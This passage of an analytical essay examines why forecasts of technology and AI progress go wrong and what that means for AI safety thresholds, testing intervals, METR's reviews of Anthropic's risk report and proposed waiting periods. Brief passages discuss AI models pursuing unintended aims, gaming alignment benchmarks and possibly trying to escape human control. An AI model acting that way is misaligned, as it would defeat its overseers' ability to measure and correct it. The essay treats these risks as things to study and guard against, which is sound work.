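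Transport experts seem to have had the same trouble. According to HSE University, a researcher on a 2026 study of Japanese Delphi forecasts suggests that medium-term errors may come from the difficulty of telling which of several similar technologies will succeed commercially. For example, battery cars and hydrogen cars do the same job, and it was hard to foresee that batteries would win. Similarly, Kott could draw a smooth curve of weapon power across seven centuries only by ignoring which weapon supplied the power.

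Blind spots of this kind could affect forecasts of both incremental advances and breakthroughs. Motives explain less of the error in AI forecasts. Superforecasters' careers didn't depend on mathematics benchmarks, yet in 2022 they underestimated AI progress on them by more than the experts did. Apreda and colleagues also studied only one industry, and developed their explanation after seeing which forecasts had failed.

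### Treating a hard result as if it needed a new method

A forecaster may naturally assume that something nobody has done will require an invention. Inventions are rare and hard to schedule, so the forecaster will give the result a low probability. If a larger version of an existing system turns out to be enough, the forecaster has used the wrong base rate.

A forecast can depend heavily on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that a new method is needed. Suppose two forecasters agree that a result has a 5% chance of being achieved in time if it requires a new method, and a 60% chance if scaling is enough. A forecaster who is 90% sure that a new method is needed should give the result a probability of about 10% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%). One who considers the two possibilities equally likely should say about 33%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of three even though they agree about how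 fast inventions arrive and how fast AI systems grow.

The best evidence that people reason this way comes from LEAP's experts. Those who thought a Millennium problem was out of reach often wrote that solving it would require conceptual breakthroughs or entirely new architectures. GPT-3's developers suggested something similar about a language test that a larger model of the same type later passed.

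A record of slow progress can encourage the assumption that progress will stay slow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a test on which AI scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, which led many people to think that meaningful progress was years away. The paper lists this among the occasions on which AI surprised experts. A score that stays near zero for four years may be the flat start of an S-curve, even if it looks like proof that the method doesn't work.

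Researchers had warned against this inference years earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, points out that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that AI performance at games and computer vision has also followed regular trends. The paper is responding to the concern that AI might be unusually hard to predict because it relies on scientific breakthroughs.

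Of the explanations in the table, this one best fits Olympiad gold and the Millennium problems. It doesn't explain the errors about solar costs, because everyone knew that manufacturers would go on refining existing panels. It also depends heavily on hindsight, since nobody has a reliable way of telling in advance which hard results an existing method can reach. Long human hibernation needed a new method, and a forecaster in 1967 who assigned it the low base rate for inventions would have been right. In the laboratory trial, forecasters made the reverse mistake by expecting models that did well on written tests to be far more useful at the bench than they were.

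### Amara's law

The futurist Roy Amara proposed that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Many forecasters treat this as established. *Technology forecasting*, an overview from the professional engineering association IEEE, lists it among the biases that practitioners must manage and credits the National Academies with identifying it.

Amara's law is a poor description of forecasts in general. Forecasters expected too much of hydrogen over two years, as the law implies, but too little of AI on MATH over one year and too little of wind power over four. Kahn and Wiener expected too much over 33 years.

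The law is about effects, though, and most of these forecasts were about performance, cost or dates. The few cases that concern effects fit it better. O'Hanlon predicted the progress of computers correctly but did not foresee how vulnerable they would make the armed forces. Lin cites a remark by Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defence secretary, that electricity did not transform warfare by electrocuting enemy troops. It did so through radio, radar, satellites and guided weapons, which would have been much harder to imagine at the start.

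Two problems remain even for effects. Amara gave no dates for the short run or the long run, so a supporter can move the boundary between them to fit almost any case. The examples are also technologies that eventually succeeded. GPS disappointed at first and later became indispensable, but the Navy's cancelled rail gun has so far only disappointed. Lin himself observes that we hear little about innovations that proved not worth the trouble. The law may be true of technologies that succeed, but that is little help to someone who doesn't yet know which ones will.

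### The case that there is no real difference

Perhaps forecasters misjudge incremental advances and breakthroughs in the same way, and the apparent difference comes from the field, the forecast horizon, the choice of questions, the scoring and the labels people apply to advances afterwards.

The most direct comparisons support this. Fye and colleagues found no significant effect of a technology's maturity or complexity on accuracy. Wise found that Americans' predictions of change between 1890 and 1940 were about as accurate as their predictions of continuity. Shekelle and Goldman's panels dealt only with what the organisers considered breakthroughs. Later judges rated 15 of the 17 forecasts close to correct or at least correct in direction and two wrong, and they identified three breakthroughs that the original panels had missed. The 2001 experts were also cautious about therapeutic angiogenesis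 (growing new blood vessels), which an article had hailed as a "breakthrough technology" the year before. They gave it only a 10% chance of replacing existing operations, and it has not replaced them.

Differences between fields, by contrast, are large and recur across studies. Albright found them for 1967, and Kott and Perconti found them for 2020. In the latter study, average accuracy ranged from 0.50 for weapons that hit targets in direct view to 0.95 for sensors. If most questions about incremental advances concern electronics and most questions about breakthroughs concern medicine or weapons, the difference in field alone could produce a gap in accuracy between the two.

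Scoring can change the result just as much. Japan's science ministry surveys experts about future technology every five years and later checks the answers. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows that about 20 years after the 1991 survey, 10% of its topics had been fully realised and another 58% partly. The success rate is therefore 10% or 68%, depending on whether partly realised topics count. The gap is wider for Kurzweil's predictions, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had scored as 86% accurate and Luu scored as 7% accurate.

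The choice of questions also favours large underestimates over large overestimates. Researchers like to build benchmarks that current AI systems fail, so scores start near zero. When forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the record stood at 6.9% and could not fall. Their forecast could therefore be at most six points too high, but as much as 87 points too low. Even unbiased forecasters would make their most memorable errors on such a benchmark by predicting scores that were too low.

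Finally, the AI rows of the table are not independent evidence. Higher scores on MATH, Olympiad gold, a Millennium problem and expert answers about virology all came from general-purpose language models that a few companies were improving very quickly. Someone who misjudged that improvement would have been wrong about all four, whether the question was about a score or a historic first.

This is a strong case, but part of it depends on lenient scoring. The 2001 panel on Alzheimer's disease gave its five possible breakthroughs chances of 30% to 40%, which implies that about two should have arrived. The judges expected none of them to arrive by 2021, yet they rated four of the five forecasts close to correct, partly because research was continuing. If the five were independent, there was about an 11% chance that none would arrive even if the panel's probabilities were right, so the result doesn't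 show that the panel was wrong. Some of the judges had also served on the original panels. A study that finds no significant effect may also have had too few forecasts to detect one.

The evidence for "no difference" is stronger for the direction of errors than for their size. Nothing in the table suggests that people consistently expect too much of breakthroughs or too little of incremental advances. But an incremental advance usually has a past trend, which limits how wrong a careful forecaster is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond could even estimate how far off their cost forecasts would probably be. A first-time result often has no such trend, so forecasters may be justifiably less certain about breakthroughs without being biased in either direction.

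### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be partly right, since they apply to different forecasts. They do imply different things about what would make the errors shrink:

| If the cause is | Errors should |
|---|---|
| Misjudged compound growth | Shrink when forecasters see doubling times or logarithmic charts |
| Neglected conditions | Grow with the number of things that must all go right, and reverse when one success among many is enough |
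| Motives | Differ between people with and without a stake in the technology |
| Fixing on a method | Shrink when the question names a function instead |
| Assuming that a new method is needed | Shrink when forecasters have good reason to think an existing method is enough |
| Amara's law | Change direction over time for the same technology |
| Only field, horizon, scoring and question choice | Be the same for both kinds of advance once those are matched |

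The existing forecasts can't confirm or rule out most of these explanations, because several conditions changed at once from case to case. An experiment could separate them better. Researchers could randomly divide forecasters into two groups and ask both for the probability that AI will achieve a particular result by a certain date. One group would first estimate how likely it is that a larger version of today's systems would be enough to achieve it. If the two groups' answers differed noticeably, that would suggest that an unexamined assumption about method had been influencing the forecasts. Scoring both groups after the date had passed, over enough questions, would show whether examining the assumption made forecasters more accurate.

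## What the errors mean for AI safety testing and limits

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Regulators therefore can't correct the forecasts just by moving every predicted date a few years earlier, and safety rules have to work when forecasts are wrong in either direction. Most current rules also contain forecasts of their own, some of which are easy to miss.

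### Capability thresholds and computing-power thresholds

The leading developers' own rules rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. The two ratings roughly correspond to incremental and breakthrough advances in the ability to cause harm.

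Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses critical capability levels. It adds early-warning tests with an alert threshold, which is meant to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Anthropic has used the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

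Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on computing power instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so the law largely lets them choose the capability thresholds.

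Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a rule based on computing power needs no test of the model. But it relies on the assumption that danger rises with computing power. The table shows when each kind of rule would apply to a newly dangerous model.

| Rule | Danger from a larger training run | Danger from a new method with little extra computing | Danger from later improvements to a released model |
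|---|---|---|---|
| **Company capability thresholds** | Yes, if the tests cover the dangerous ability | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the company tests again |
| **EU AI Act** | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations | Not below the line, unless the Commission designates the model | The developer's further training counts, but better tools and longer reasoning do not |
| **SB 53** | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Not below the line | Further training by the developer counts, but outsiders' tools do not |

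The gaps matter most for models below the threshold. Developers of models above it have to look for dangers from any source, and whether they find them depends on how good their tests are. The leading companies' newest models are almost certainly above the threshold, but outsiders can't easily check which models are. Costa found no public estimate of training computation for any of the closed models from 2026 in his sample.

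Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models while staying under a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that algorithms become 1.6 to 4.5 times as efficient each year. At those rates, in one and a half to five years a developer could need only 10²⁵ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and from 2027 a California state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Both processes depend on someone noticing in time that the old threshold no longer works.

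### How wide the safety margin must be

Suppose a company tests its models every *t* months, and the ability it worries about doubles every *d* months. Between one test and the next, that ability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). If the company wants its alarm to go off before a model becomes dangerous, it has to set the alarm below the dangerous level by at least that factor:

margin ≥ 2^(t/d)

With tests every six months, the margin must be a factor of about 1.8 if the ability doubles every seven months, and about 2.8 if it doubles every four months. If a model became dangerous once it could do tasks that take a person 40 hours, the alarm would have to go off at 22 hours in the slower case and 14 hours in the faster one.

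A sudden jump multiplies the margin again. The last column below adds one in which the ability triples overnight.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 4 months, plus a threefold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8.0 | 24 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

More frequent testing almost removes the part of the margin that covers steady growth, but it doesn't reduce the part that covers a jump. Even with monthly tests, the margin in the last column can't fall below three. Testers can calculate the margin for a known trend, but nobody knows how large a jump to allow for.

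In practice, margins have to be wider still. They must cover the time until safeguards are working, so a company that tests every six months and takes two months to analyse its results and respond needs a margin of 4 at the faster rate. METR's time horizons could also be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would raise the margin of 2.8 to about 6.5. And the formula works only for abilities that can be measured on a scale where scores keep doubling. There is no such scale for skill with viruses, so a company has to rely on judgment there.

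### METR's review and the limits of current models

In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

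The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing.

A model's limited ability is a good reason not to worry much about that model, but it is no guide to the next one. Anyone who relies on limited ability therefore has to forecast how long the limits will last. The report covered models as of 15 July, and METR's review came out on 20 October. If the relevant abilities were doubling every four months, they would have grown by more than 70% between those dates. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own argument, that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

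METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the report, on AI that automates research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use if experts with confidential data can't tell, almost four months later, whether the models have crossed it.

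The evidence had been weaker in February. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on this evidence alone (METR, 2026). METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, which no company can have beforehand. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

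### Better prediction from trends and small models

Developers and governments could respond by trying to forecast better. Only a forecast gives warning before a dangerous model exists, and some precautions take a long time to prepare. A developer may need months to secure its systems against theft, and lawmakers usually need years to pass a law. Developers can sometimes make accurate forecasts, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's loss.

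The main objection to extrapolation is that it works worst where safety teams need it most, which is in predicting when a model will first do something that every smaller model has failed to do. Developers also can't extrapolate to a method that nobody has invented yet.

People outside the companies have much less information. Costa found that only seven of 62 systems had both a public estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Changes to the tests also affect the estimates. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both an older and a newer version of its tasks, and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to growth of about 2.3 times on the new one. A seven-month doubling time on the old scale would then become 5.8 months on the new one, and the margin for tests run every six months would rise from 1.8 to 2.0 with no change in the models. Because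 the comparison covers only seven systems, the true difference could be much smaller.

Companies also have reasons to keep the best evidence private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Even with access to it, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about what it meant.

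Forecasts are still useful for deciding when to start preparing. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating them as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an invasion without first agreeing on how likely it is. Forecasts are much less useful for deciding whether to skip testing a model that is expected to be safe.

### Frequent tests with rules fixed in advance

A good test can detect an ability whether it came from scaling, a new training method or a better tool built after the model's release, so testers don't need to predict its source. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI starts to transform society in the late 2020s. They want decision-makers to decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI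 research.

Both triggers may be fairly close. METR's latest time horizon is already about one work week. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, although leading a task may not mean automating it.

The timing of tests matters as well as their number, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it. After a trial assessment of how AI companies use agents internally, METR (2026) concluded that regularly reviewing a whole company was a much more promising way to assess misalignment risks than reviewing a single model at release.

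Setting the rules in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Experts had said that AI matching the top virologists would make a major epidemic about five times as likely, but a later panel's estimate showed no such rise. With a written rule, people might have had to explain the difference.

The strongest objection is that the tests may not measure the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to game them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If the tests don't measure the danger, running them monthly instead of twice a year would only add unreliable results.

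Companies can also rewrite their rules. The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, because a threshold written for last year's models may measure the wrong thing. A rule that treated a high virology score as proof that beginners could make viruses would have looked too strict after the laboratory trial. But if a company can change a rule as its models approach the threshold, outsiders again have to forecast what the company will do.

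### A required wait

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a rule that depends less on knowing what a new model can do. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists this speed limit on AI that improves itself among five elements for legislation, which also include risk assessments and testing. In a passage quoted by Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the wait is "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

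The best argument for a waiting period is that it works even when capabilities jump. With regular tests, a company could use a much stronger model for months before the next test. A waiting period prevents a new model from contributing to its successor until the period ends, whatever the size or cause of the jump, and gives evaluators time to measure it.

A wait helps only if evaluators finish before it ends. METR published its two reviews 97 and 113 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered, so even a 90-day wait starting on that date would have ended before either review came out. Evaluators working inside the company, which Amodei also proposes, could probably be faster.

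Others object that the wait would delay superintelligence too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

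The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If ability doubles every four months, a model two months older is still about 70% as capable. These results also come from a forecasting model, and progress was slower than its makers' 2025 predictions. The exact number of days therefore deserves little trust, though the reasoning behind it is more convincing.

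Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this and Amodei's own recommendation to commercial pressure, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait later. Häggström calculates that even if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and no progress happens during the waits, 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total. On the same generous assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add one to one and a half years. He thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do.

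Other critics distrust the source of the proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

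The proposal itself also has gaps. It restricts the use of a model for AI research, so it would do little about a model that helps someone hack a network or make a virus. Someone also has to decide what "significantly greater capabilities" means. Four improvements of 20% each would more than double an ability, but a company might argue that none of them was significant. A waiting period works best for a single large jump, while regular tests are better at catching a series of small steps, so lawmakers have good reason to require both.

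### The cost of false alarms

All three responses will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm. A precaution is still worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the alarm is right. Finley's tornado warnings were right 28 times out of 100, so they were worth heeding for anyone whose shelter cost less than 28% of the damage it would prevent.

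Experts' estimates for biology suggest that an alarm could be wrong most of the time and still be useful. The experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% in the same scenario with safeguards in place. The safeguards would therefore prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year if the alarm is right, and an average of at least 85 a year if only one alarm in ten is right. The estimates are shaky, but the safeguards, such as screening orders for genetic material, are fairly cheap.

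Delaying a model does more harm. Amodei opposes a general pause because it would postpone benefits in medicine and science and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Häggström considers extinction so much worse that these losses hardly matter. They disagree more about how likely the alarm is to be true than about how to weigh a false one, and past forecasts can't show how likely it is.

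A developer can recover some of what it loses by delaying training. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

False alarms can also make people less careful later, as may have happened when forecasters lowered their risk estimates after the laboratory trial.

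A wide safety margin makes early alarms more likely. The company that sets its alarm at 14 hours does so because it expects a four-month doubling time. If the true figure is seven months, its models will take ten and a half months to reach 40 hours instead of six, so the company will take precautions four and a half months too soon. If it also allows for a threefold jump that never comes, the alarm will go off at about five hours, almost 22 months before its models reach 40 hours. Few companies would delay training that long because of a safety margin. They could respond to the early alarm by testing every month instead of every six, and delay training only after a second alarm set closer to the dangerous level.
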